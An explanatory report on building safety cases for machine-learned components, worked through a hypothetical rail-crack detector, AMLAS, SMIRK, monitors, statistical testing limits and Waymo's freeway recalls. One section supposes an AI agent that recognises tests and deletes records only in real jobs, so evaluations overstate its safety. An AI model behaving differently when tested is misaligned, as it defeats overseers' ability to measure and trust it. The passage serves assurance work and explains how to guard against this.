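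The outcome would have been different if her manager had told her that the system had already passed a bias audit, as it had in the example. The Office of Rail and Road's guidance *Human Factors and Ergonomics* describes how organisations rely on people to make up for design flaws and may then blame them when things go wrong. For the track operator, cases in which an inspector stopped trains by mistake and was not penalised would be good evidence of authority.

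Overruling a system too readily is also dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the warship USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

### When the system works faster than its reviewers

Military targeting shows how heavily an argument can depend on human review. The US military's Maven system combines data from many sensors to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, an Army corps used it before 2026 to match, with only 20 people, the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed over 2,000. US commanders reportedly used Maven extensively in the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

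An American strike in the Iran war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the cause is still disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its Maven software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

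A human could have made the final decision under any of these accounts. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful reviewer using the same information could have approved the same target. If commanders ignored warnings, somebody had noticed the problem but could not stop the strike. More review time would help in some of these cases but not all, so it is too early to draw a lesson about AI from Minab.

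AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, create a similar problem in offices. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce plans, intermediate results and requests for permission faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Users who get many requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. Experienced programmers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, which saves time only as long as the agent follows the plan.

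Suppose the track operator uses an agent to order parts, book repair teams and update defect records. If the agent takes 600 actions an hour and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to check each one, the supervisor can check 120, or a fifth of them. Requiring approval for all 600 would either slow the agent to the supervisor's pace or lead the supervisor to approve actions without properly checking them.

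The operator could instead make a narrower claim that it can support, such as "an engineer approves every change to a closure deadline before it takes effect". If there are ten such changes an hour, the engineer has six minutes for each. The operator would then need other evidence that the remaining 590 actions can't cause serious harm, for example by showing that the agent has no way to delete a defect record.

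Mitchell and colleagues also worry that poor supervision could feed back into training. In the track example, if the supplier used inspectors' decisions to retrain its model, every crack an inspector wrongly dismissed would become an example of sound rail.

### The rail industry's principles

RSSB has developed seven principles for designing and using AI to suit the people who work with it. The team reviewed 187 papers, mostly about cars, healthcare and aviation, and then refined a draft through interviews with experts (Leach, McCulloch and Arnes, 2025, *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence*). The questions in the table apply each principle to the track example.

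| Principle | A question for the track operator |
|---|---|
| User empowerment | Do inspectors have time to study the photographs on which the model does badly? |
| Ongoing capability development | Can they still find cracks without flags? |
| Collaborative human-AI teamwork | Who is responsible for noticing that the camera lens is dirty? |
| Transparency and explainability | Can an inspector see which mark on the rail caused the flag? |
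| Calibrated trust | Do inspectors know how often the model misses defects at welds, as well as on average? |
| Ethical awareness | Does the model work worse on some passengers' lines than on others? |
| Proactive organisational readiness | Are enough trained inspectors in post before the first run? |

Readiness is perhaps the easiest to neglect, because a project team can finish the software on time and leave staffing for later. The *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Europe's Rail, 2026), on automatic train operation, recommends rating the readiness of people and organisations as well as the technology.

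The principles are a useful list of what to examine, but they don't define what counts as passing, and Leach and colleagues had not yet applied them to real railway projects when they wrote. Some principles could also conflict. Explanations are meant to help people judge a system's output, but Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely. Close teamwork also has a drawback, because an inspector who sees the model's answer first is no longer an independent check on it.

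The operator could use inspectors in both ways. For most flags, inspectors could see the model's output straight away, which helps them deal with false alarms quickly. For a random sample of all photographs, including unflagged ones, they could record their own judgement before seeing the model's output. If the sample covered 5% of photographs and inspectors found 60% of the missed defects in it, they would catch only about one of the 30. But the sample would show the operator how often the model misses defects that a person can see, which checking only flagged photographs can't reveal.

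## Why do learned components weaken the usual argument?

With conventional software, engineers can often work out from the program itself why it misses defects and which ones it will miss next. They can't do this with a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, so its safety argument has to rely much more on test results. Those results measure how often the component misses defects, but they don't explain the misses or predict the next ones.

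### What engineers lose when behaviour comes from data

Suppose a conventional program measures every dark line in a photograph of a rail and flags any line wider than one millimetre. An assessor can trace that requirement to an instruction in the code, and the instruction to a test. The same instruction handles every line above the limit, so a few tests near one millimetre are also good evidence about lines of five millimetres. If a test fails, a programmer can find the faulty instruction, correct it and check what else depends on it. However, engineers can trace only the requirements that somebody wrote down, and on the Cambrian lines nobody had recorded the need for separate data paths.

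This program would be a poor crack detector, because shadows, grease and scratches also make dark lines, and nobody knows how to write rules that reliably tell them from cracks. Developers therefore use photographs that people have labelled in place of a detailed specification. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output mostly matches the labels.

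An assessor can't trace a requirement such as "flag every crack longer than ten millimetres" to any particular parameter in a learned model. Success on one photograph doesn't guarantee success on a similar one, because no written rule covers both. When the model misses a crack, developers can retrain it with more examples, but this may change its answers on other photographs.

In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) call the difference between what engineers intend and what they have specified the "semantic gap". They attribute part of it to the operating environment, since nobody can list everything a train may meet on an open line. They conclude that established methods such as requirement-based testing become impossible, which seems too strong because developers still test learned components against requirements. But passing those tests is weaker evidence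 than it would be for conventional code.

### AMLAS, from hazard to deployment

The best-known method for filling this gap is AMLAS. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages, each with a GSN template for its part of the argument.

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
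| Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the system's hazard analysis gives it | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's role | Whether the hazard analysis found the right requirements |
| Safety requirements | Numerical targets for the model capture those requirements | Expert review or simulation | Which measure and threshold count as safe |
| Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough | Labelling records and checks on the data | How much variety is enough |
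| Learning | The development method is suitable, and the chosen model meets its targets in internal tests | Development log and test results | How to trade missed objects against false alarms |
| Verification | The model meets its targets on data that the developers never used | Independent tests and sometimes mathematical proof | Whether the test cases are hard and varied enough |
| Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the real system | Tests on the final hardware and a monitoring plan | Which assumptions to monitor and when to act |

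*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the stages for a driverless car that must recognise stop signs. Scoping might begin with how many signs a careful and competent driver would miss in 1,000 miles. The developers also need to know how many signs the car will encounter, how many camera frames will show each one, and the car's stopping distance. From these figures they derive three requirements: detect a stop sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

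If developers pool all the frames, a model could meet the 95% target while never detecting one sign in 20. AMLAS assumes that the wider hazard analysis is right. When developers applied it to a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, deployment revealed a hazard that the first analysis had missed. The model could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

At the requirements stage, Paterson and colleagues replace the three figures with one score, mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. They require the model to score at least 0.90 in different levels of rain, fog, glare and daylight, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. Because a good result on one kind of error could hide a bad result on another, the developers must also show that a model scoring 0.90 meets all three original requirements.

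The data then have to cover these conditions. Multiplying the levels that Paterson and colleagues list gives up to 1,728 combinations, so even 100 photographs of each would come to 172,800. Some combinations will be rare on real roads. In the example, the developers have too few photographs in heavy rain and add synthetic ones. The photographs come from Germany, so the developers also have to remove signs that don't exist in Britain.

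Training produces many candidate models, and several may meet the targets. The developers choose one by weighing the danger of missing a sign against the danger of stopping suddenly for no reason, and they record why. Testers who had no part in development then try the chosen model on deliberately difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. For some models, mathematicians can prove that fog below a certain density will not change the model's answer for any photograph in the test set. Such a proof depends on how well the equations represent fog, and it doesn't cover other photographs. These proof methods also can't yet handle the large networks common in industry.

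Finally, the car's computer may need a lighter version of the software, which stores the parameters less precisely, so the developers repeat the tests on that computer. They also plan how to detect conditions outside the original operating context.

AMLAS gives developers a place to record each judgement and gives assessors something specific to challenge, but people still have to make the judgements. Paterson and colleagues say it is an open question how to define precise safety measures, justify the data on safety grounds and keep the evidence valid during use.

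### A complete safety case for a simulated car

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) believe *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people outside the York team. SMIRK is a car emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. When radar shows the car will hit something within four seconds, a learned model with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one and further checks pass, the car brakes as hard as it can.

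The team kept the operating context very small: a rural road in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case still needed 34 items of evidence. It covers two hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" (braking hard for no reason). Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

SMIRK's anomaly detector, a second learned model, rejects images that look too different from the training data. Engineers who had not developed the models tested SMIRK with and without the detector, using pedestrian figures that were not in the training data.

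| Measure | Requirement | Pedestrian detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The pedestrian detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections. Adding the anomaly detector let SMIRK meet all its requirements but made it miss far more pedestrians. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on the limits. The team took the 93% target from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked it in tests, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

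The measures also don't correspond exactly to the hazards. Borg and colleagues counted a detection as false if the model's box overlapped too little with the box around the real pedestrian. Most of the remaining false detections were of distant children, and braking for them would have been correct.

Tests of the whole system show the opposite problem, in which the detector works but the car still hits someone. The team chose 25 scenarios with pedestrians from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 but avoided a collision in only 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and the car had too little room to stop and had barely slowed when it hit them.

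SMIRK's biggest weakness as evidence about real roads is that its simulator contained only what the team put there. The objects it had to ignore were simple shapes, such as cubes and pyramids, so its success with them is little evidence of how it would handle deer or plastic bags. The companies involved were so worried about liability that the team removed most records of who had contributed what. A real operator would need those records to establish who is responsible for each claim.

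### Finding the track ahead of a driverless train

Germany's safe.trAIn project aims to produce a safety case for a driverless regional train on an open railway. Schnitzer and colleagues use one of its components, a model that marks which pixels in a camera image show the track. They take known weaknesses of learned components and turn each into requirements that an assessor can mark as met or not met.

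Inaccurate labels are one weakness. When labelling images of a railway, one person might mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track, so the project needs written guidelines, a test for labellers and checks on a sample of their work. To measure the effect of labelling errors, developers can train the same model twice, once on accurate labels and once on deliberately altered ones, and compare the results.

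Developers also need synthetic data because real images of railway accidents are scarce. A model should score about equally well on real and synthetic images, but that result depends heavily on which images the developers compare. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore also compare activity inside the network. If synthetic images produce very different patterns from real ones, developers should doubt the synthetic images even if the scores match.

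To assess robustness, developers test the model with dust on the lens, bad weather, unusual light and partly hidden track, then search for troublesome conditions that nobody listed. Schnitzer and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks because the project's risk analysis rated them very unlikely, but they require experts to approve that reasoning.

These requirements are more specific than the general stages of AMLAS, but experts still have to set almost every threshold. For example, the share of labels that somebody must check is given only as "x%". Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not estimate the probability of harm. A track detector could therefore pass every check without the operator knowing how often it might endanger passengers.

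### Cars that follow instructions

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produces driving actions. A passenger's instruction to reverse is harmless in an empty yard but could kill somebody standing behind the car.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two reusable arguments in GSN, one for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts safe ones. A car that refused everything would satisfy only the first claim, and refusing an instruction to stop could be dangerous. Standard hazard analysis lists only harmful events, so the paper extends it to include safe instructions and their expected results. It covers nine situations, such as overtaking, changing lanes and reversing.

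They then built part of a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator. They left ambiguous instructions, deliberately misleading instructions, and conflicts between different kinds of input to future work. These are serious gaps, because whether an instruction is safe depends on what is around the car. If the model fails to detect a child behind the car, it may accept an instruction to reverse that it would otherwise refuse. The argument about instructions therefore depends on an argument about vision, which has all the difficulties of SMIRK and must cover a much larger operating context.

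### How much can testing show?

The track model missed 30 of 1,000 defects, a miss rate of 3% with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 4%. This estimate is precise enough to compare two models or decide how many inspectors to hire, but safety claims often concern much rarer failures.

If a component fails in a share *p* of cases, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. For small values of *p*, that rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 clean tests support a claim of at most one failure in 100, but a claim of at most one in a million needs about three million tests. If the operator's lines produce 2,000 visible defects a year, collecting three million would take 1,500 years.

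The rule also requires independent tests drawn from the conditions of real use. Suppose the operator tests its model on 3,000 photographs without a failure, but they show only 150 defects, each photographed 20 times. If the model tends to get all the photographs of a defect right or all of them wrong, the operator has only about 150 independent tests. This raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 0.1% to 2%. The independent test of SMIRK used more than 208,000 images, but they showed only three human figures on one kind of road, so they are good evidence about those figures but much weaker evidence about any other figure.

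Rare failures are the hardest to measure by testing, in conventional software as well as in learned components. But with conventional software, engineers can also examine the logic and rule out whole classes of failure without running it. They have much less evidence of this kind for a learned component, so they have to rely mainly on testing to assess its rare failures.

### What general-purpose models add

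Paterson and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models with one job, such as recognising signs. A general-purpose model has no single job, so at the scoping stage nobody can fully describe what it does. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train these models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover many of their abilities afterwards. A new way of wording requests, or further training, can bring out behaviour that earlier tests did not.

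Suppose the track operator tests a language model for summarising defect reports. A clerk then finds that it also predicts how fast a crack will grow, and starts using its predictions to schedule repairs. The safety case contains no claim about those predictions, and the tests of summaries are not evidence that they are accurate. The operator could prevent this use by giving staff a form that accepts only a report and returns only a summary. That would make the model less useful, but the operator would know what to test.

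Checking the answers is also harder. An engineer can measure a crack at the trackside, but two good summaries of the same report may differ. Lee and colleagues describe how developers instead argue that a model is no worse than expert opinion or an existing system. Often nobody has formally certified the existing system.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which would weaken the evidence. Habli and colleagues mention early safety arguments about whether an advanced model could hide its behaviour until deployment. Even without a plan to deceive, a model may respond differently to real reports if every test report is short, tidy and obviously invented.

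Suppose an AI agent wrongly deletes a defect record in one of every 100 jobs, but never when it recognises that the job is a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the operator will measure one deletion in 1,000 tests and think the agent is ten times safer than it is. More tests of the same kind would make that figure more precise but no more accurate. If the agent recognised every test, even three million clean results would not show how it behaves in real work.

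The operator can make tests harder for the agent to recognize by building them from past jobs, with the original files and their untidy details. It can also have staff check a random sample of the agent's live work and compare the error rate with the test results. A large difference would be a warning, though the sample would probably be too small to reveal rare errors. To guard against those, the operator needs some way to limit the harm the agent can do.

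### Can a monitor carry the argument?

The main response to these problems is to accept that a learned component will make mistakes and to add a conventional monitor that stops those mistakes from causing harm. The Military Aviation Authority recommends this for aircraft. Hawkins and colleagues let developers set a less demanding requirement for the learned component if conventional components provide a backup.

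If a model and its monitor fail independently, the operator can support a low error rate with far less testing. Suppose the model makes a dangerous error in one case in 1,000, and the monitor fails to stop one such error in 1,000. Together they let through one in a million. The operator could support each figure with roughly 3,000 failure-free tests instead of testing the whole system three million times. But the failures may not be independent, since dim light could defeat a camera-based monitor as well as the model.

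The argument can rest on the monitor when the monitor has reliable information of its own and can force the system into a safe state in time. For example, a program that limits an aircraft's bank angle can use the aircraft's instruments. If a database doesn't give an AI agent permission to delete records, the agent can't delete them, even if it behaves differently in tests than in use. In both cases, engineers can assure the monitor with the usual methods and need to know little about the model.

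The track operator could use a conventional program to check that the train kept below its speed limit and that the photographs were sharp. But the program couldn't reliably confirm from a photograph that a rail has no crack, which is why the operator needs the model.

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues tested both kinds of monitor on a learned signal detector for a train in a shunting yard. One monitor used a map of the signals. It ignored detections where the map showed no signal, and stopped the train if the detector found nothing where the map showed one. The other used conventional image processing to check the part of the camera image where the detector had found a signal. They ran 500 simulations of each combination.

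| Monitors | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled, in simulation units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 |
| Image checker | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Map | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Map and image checker | 63.0% | 216.8 |

Without a monitor, the train was perfectly safe because it stopped almost immediately for signals that did not exist. The map let it move and gave the best result of the useful set-ups. Adding the image checker removed every false detection but raised the number of dangerous runs from 86 to 185, because the checker also rejected real signals. In some runs, the detector correctly found a proceed signal that then changed to stop. The map no longer protected the train, since the detector had already found the signal there, so the train could run past the stop signal if the checker rejected it.

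When Gruteser and colleagues prevented the checker from rejecting stop signals, 80.4% of runs were safe, which is too close to the map's 82.8% to tell apart with 500 runs. So most of the damage came from letting the checker cancel warnings. The simulation used images from videos and changed signals or other equipment at random in about a quarter of its steps, so these percentages are not estimates for a real railway. They still show that an extra monitor can make a system more dangerous.

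SMIRK's anomaly detector could also cancel braking but never start it. It was itself a learned component, trained on the same three human figures as the pedestrian detector. In Borg and colleagues' results, it added 2,762 missed detections across all distances, and 2,546 of them (92%) were images of a construction worker. The miss rate for him rose from about 0.1% to 3.8%, probably because he looked unlike the figures in the training data. Once the anomaly detector had rejected an object, SMIRK treated it as an anomaly from then on, so it would not brake for a person who had been rejected even once. By contrast, if the pedestrian detector misses somebody in one image, it can still find them a tenth of a second later.

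Removing the anomaly detector's ability to cancel braking would have made SMIRK fail its limit on false detections. On a road, both braking and not braking can kill, so a monitor has to identify what is in front of the car to determine which is safer. A train can usually stop safely, so a railway monitor with a reliable map can be useful without recognising anything in the image.

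## What happens to the argument when the system or its surroundings change?

The track operator tested one version of its model on photographs from certain lines, with the inspectors and closure rules it had at the time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act physically, warns against presuming that old evidence is still valid after a "material change". Operators don't have the resources to recheck everything after every change, so they need to know which changes are material to which claims.

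### Which claims does a change affect?

| Change | In the track example | Claim that loses support | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | The train photographs rails on concrete slabs, but every rail in the tests lay on stone ballast | The model flags nearly all the defects in its photographs | Share of photographs that show slab track |
| New users or uses | Planners use the number of flags to decide which rails to replace next year | None, because the case never claimed that flags measure wear | Other departments ask for the data |
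| Altered policy | Managers extend the repair deadline from 7 days to 14 | The rules close the line before a defect breaks the rail | An edit to the rulebook |
| Staff who adapt to the tool | Inspectors dismiss flags near welds at a glance, because most of them are false | Inspectors confirm nearly all the real defects | Time spent on each flag falls |
| Supplier update | The supplier installs a retrained model overnight | Every claim that depends on tests of the old version | The version number on the train |

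A new deadline has a date and an owner, so the railway's usual process for assessing changes can deal with it, but staff adapt without asking anybody, so changes in how they work may not go through it. If the typical time inspectors spend on each flag drifts from 30 seconds to 12 over a year, the trial in which they confirmed 95% of defects no longer reflects how they work.

One change can also cause another. Inspectors may check less carefully after an update makes the model more accurate, and a retest of the model alone would not detect this.

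Supplier updates are a particular problem with general-purpose models. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and can change without notice. This undermines the traditional assumption that an organisation can freeze a system after assuring it. The operator could demand notice in its contract, or pay to stay on one version, though that only postpones the problem if the supplier eventually retires that version. It could also send the model the same few hundred photographs every night, since different answers would suggest that something had changed.

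### A kind of track that nobody tested

Suppose that 10% of the defects in service are on slab track, which the tests did not cover, and that the operator doesn't know how the model performs there. In the worst case, the model misses all of these defects, and its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 100% = 12.7%, more than four times the rate in the tests. If inspectors still dismiss 5% of correct flags, the model and inspectors together miss about 17% of defects, up from 7.9%.

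The 12.7% is a limit rather than a forecast. The model probably finds many defects on slab track, because a crack looks much the same whatever is under the rail, but that is a guess, so it can't count as evidence in the safety case.

Slab track contributes 10 of the 12.7 percentage points, so even a perfect result from more testing on ballast would leave a worst case of 10%. A small test on slab track would lower it much more. If the model found all of 60 known defects there, the operator could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of slab-track defects, and the overall worst case would fall to about 3.2%. An operator that can't find 60 such defects could inspect slab track some other way and limit the claim about the model to ballast.

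The worst case also changes with the railway. If slab track's share of defects grows to 20%, the limit rises to 22.4%, even though the model hasn't changed. The operator can predict this from its construction plans, before the model misses anything.

### Connecting the argument to live data

A dynamic safety case is one that the operator connects to measurements from the working system to see when a claim stops holding. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American safety standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products that uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false as written, even if nobody has been hurt.

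This makes an SPI different from an ordinary performance figure. The operator claims that an inspector looks at *every* flag within 24 hours. If 3% of flags wait longer, the claim is false, even if the average review time is six hours. The SPI should therefore count the late flags.

Thresholds are harder to set when the measurement is noisy. Suppose the operator compares the model's output each month with 100 defects that ultrasonic inspection or trackside staff have found, and starts a review if the model missed six or more. With a true miss rate of 3%, this would cause a false alarm about once a year. But if the miss rate doubled to 6%, there would still be a 44% chance in any given month that the check would not trigger a review. A lower threshold would catch more real problems but also cause more needless reviews, which staff might learn to ignore.

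The indicator also has to measure the real state of the system. On the Cambrian lines, the signallers' screen kept showing speed restrictions that the computer had already lost.

In versioned evidence, each test result is labelled with the version of the model, rules and equipment it applies to. After an update, the operator can list the claims that depend on software it no longer runs. Lee and colleagues propose tools that would update the safety case after each round of design or testing, let a government body or accredited third party check it, and store the approved versions in a shared registry. Such tools could keep the records in order, but someone would still have to decide whether an old result applies to a new version.

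Finally, the operator needs to know what it will do when an indicator crosses its threshold. Stopping all inspections could be more dangerous than continuing, so it would usually want a restricted mode, a narrower use for which the evidence still holds. For example, it could keep the model on ballasted track and send people to walk the slab track. It also needs evidence that this fallback would work. If it has cut its track-walking staff by half since it bought the cameras, it may not have enough people to do those inspections.

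### How safe operation can add confidence

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, makes a calculation for airliners similar to the one for slab track. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in 100. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces an accident risk of up to 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about one in 1,000, per flight. Almost all of this risk comes from the chance that the certification was wrong. Reducing the accident rate of the safer 90% to one in a billion flights would barely change the total.

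Accident-free flights are some evidence that an airliner is safe, because a very dangerous one would probably have had an accident by now. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to calculate how strong that evidence is. With ordinary Bayesian methods, an assessor has to say how likely every possible accident rate is, which few people can honestly do. With the conservative version, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most *q*", and the calculation assumes the worst about the other 10%.

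If the rate in that remaining 10% is *r*, the risk on the next flight after *n* safe ones is at most:

[0.9*q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 0.1*r*(1 − *r*)ⁿ] ÷ [0.9(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − *r*)ⁿ]

Nobody knows *r*, so the method uses the value that makes the answer largest. That value is roughly 1/*n*, because a much higher *r* is implausible after many safe flights and a much lower one adds little risk.

Strigini also discusses "backup" claims, such as "even if my main claim is wrong, the rate is no worse than one in 100". The table shows the highest risk on the next flight, with *q* at one in 10 million.

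| Safe flights so far | No backup claim | Backup claim of one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 250,000 |

The backup claim helps a lot at the start but adds nothing after about 100 flights. This is a good reason to start with a limited service and strong safeguards, then relax them as the record grows. Even after 10,000 safe flights, the limit is still about 40 times the one in 10 million that the manufacturer set out to prove.

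The calculation assumes that the next flight is like the earlier ones, in an aircraft of the same design. An update can therefore send the operator back to the top of the table, unless the operator can argue separately that the new version is no worse. If the track operator's lines produce 2,000 visible defects a year and the supplier replaces the model every month, each version builds up a record of only about 170 defects. The operator also has to know that its record is clean, but a missed crack may stay hidden for months.

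### When monitoring comes too late

When accidents are rare, counting them is a poor way to tell whether a change has made a system less safe. Suppose broken rails derail one train every 20 years on average on the operator's network, and a new model doubles that rate. The network would still have an 82% chance of no derailments in the first two years, compared with 90% at the old rate. So the operator has to track more frequent events, such as missed cracks, and assume that they rise and fall with derailments. That assumption can be wrong, because a new model may miss fewer cracks overall but more of the dangerous ones.

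An indicator also covers only hazards that somebody thought of. The operator could count events that don't match any hazard in its record, such as a flag that appears and disappears on successive runs, and treat a rising number as a reason to look again. This count depends on staff reporting oddities that did no harm.

Updates, like the actions of AI agents, may come too fast for anyone to review. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) proposes tracking each assumption and measuring "invalidation latency", roughly the delay between an assumption becoming false and the organisation adjusting its arrangements.

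If the track supplier releases a version every two weeks and the operator takes three weeks to test one, a train that installs updates automatically will always run an untested version. Holding updates back avoids this but also delays repairs to dangerous faults. The operator might reasonably install an urgent repair at once and have inspectors check every photograph until the tests are complete, though it could do this only occasionally.

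### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones the following spring. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports 13 incidents in April and May, in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped freeway trips, recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update, and began gradually resuming the trips in late July.

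The problem came back, with recall documents listing eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. It says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. By the end of November it had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles but had no final fix for the closed-lane problem.

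The DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In the terms of a dynamic safety case, this change put the cars into a restricted mode. City service continued, at more than half a million rides a week.

In September, Waymo reported that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, over 270 million driverless miles to the end of June. These figures don't contradict the DMV's order, because the two are evidence about different claims.

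Strong evidence supports the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets. Waymo's data to March 2026 show 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas. The comparison provides almost no evidence about freeways, which Waymo says it excluded from the human benchmark because it had too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Including freeways would still not have revealed the closed-lane problem, because a car that drives past road workers without hitting anyone does not add to the injury count.

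The eleven incidents are evidence against a narrower claim, that the cars recognise closed freeway lanes and stay out of them. A useful SPI would divide entries by closures encountered, because eleven entries would be a terrible result if the cars had met 20 closures and a much better one if they had met 20,000. The operator should also set a threshold before service resumes. If Waymo had resumed in July on the condition that two entries would stop freeway trips again, the trips would have stopped well before the eleventh entry. Instead, up to six weeks passed between the first of these incidents and the restriction.

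I think the incidents cast some doubt on the city service. City streets have roadworks too, and the second November recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, which police also use on city streets. Waymo fixed that problem before it filed the recall. Lower speeds make some mistakes less dangerous, and the city injury record is good, so continuing the service seems reasonable. But its safety case should contain separate evidence about closures and hand signals, because the injury rate can't show how the cars handle them.

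Pooling can also hide differences between software releases and between vehicles. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo says in its method that dividing the miles by software release would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles make up most of the total. It decides beforehand whether a release is safe enough, using its own safety framework and safety case rather than the injury figures.

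Safety results also differ by city, so a claim about one city needs evidence from that city. In Waymo's March data, the reduction in injury crashes was 90% in San Francisco but 62% in Los Angeles. An independent study of about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's later data show 79% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two Austin results cover different crashes and years, so they don't necessarily conflict.

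Waymo must provide enough evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to California's freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV noted that the latest construction-zone incident happened despite earlier corrective actions. Tests that only replay the known incidents would therefore be weak evidence. Better tests would include layouts of cones, signs and lorries that Waymo's engineers had not seen when they wrote the fix.

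### What automated-driving rules require

California already ties some safety paperwork to changes in the system. California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan in August because Waymo was expanding its area and introducing a new vehicle. That process works for changes a company plans, but not for changes others make to the road, such as a crew moving its cones. Under the state's new rules, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or stay out of, as Sierra Daily News reports. This partly addresses the problem by giving the cars information that doesn't depend on their cameras, but only where an official has declared a zone.

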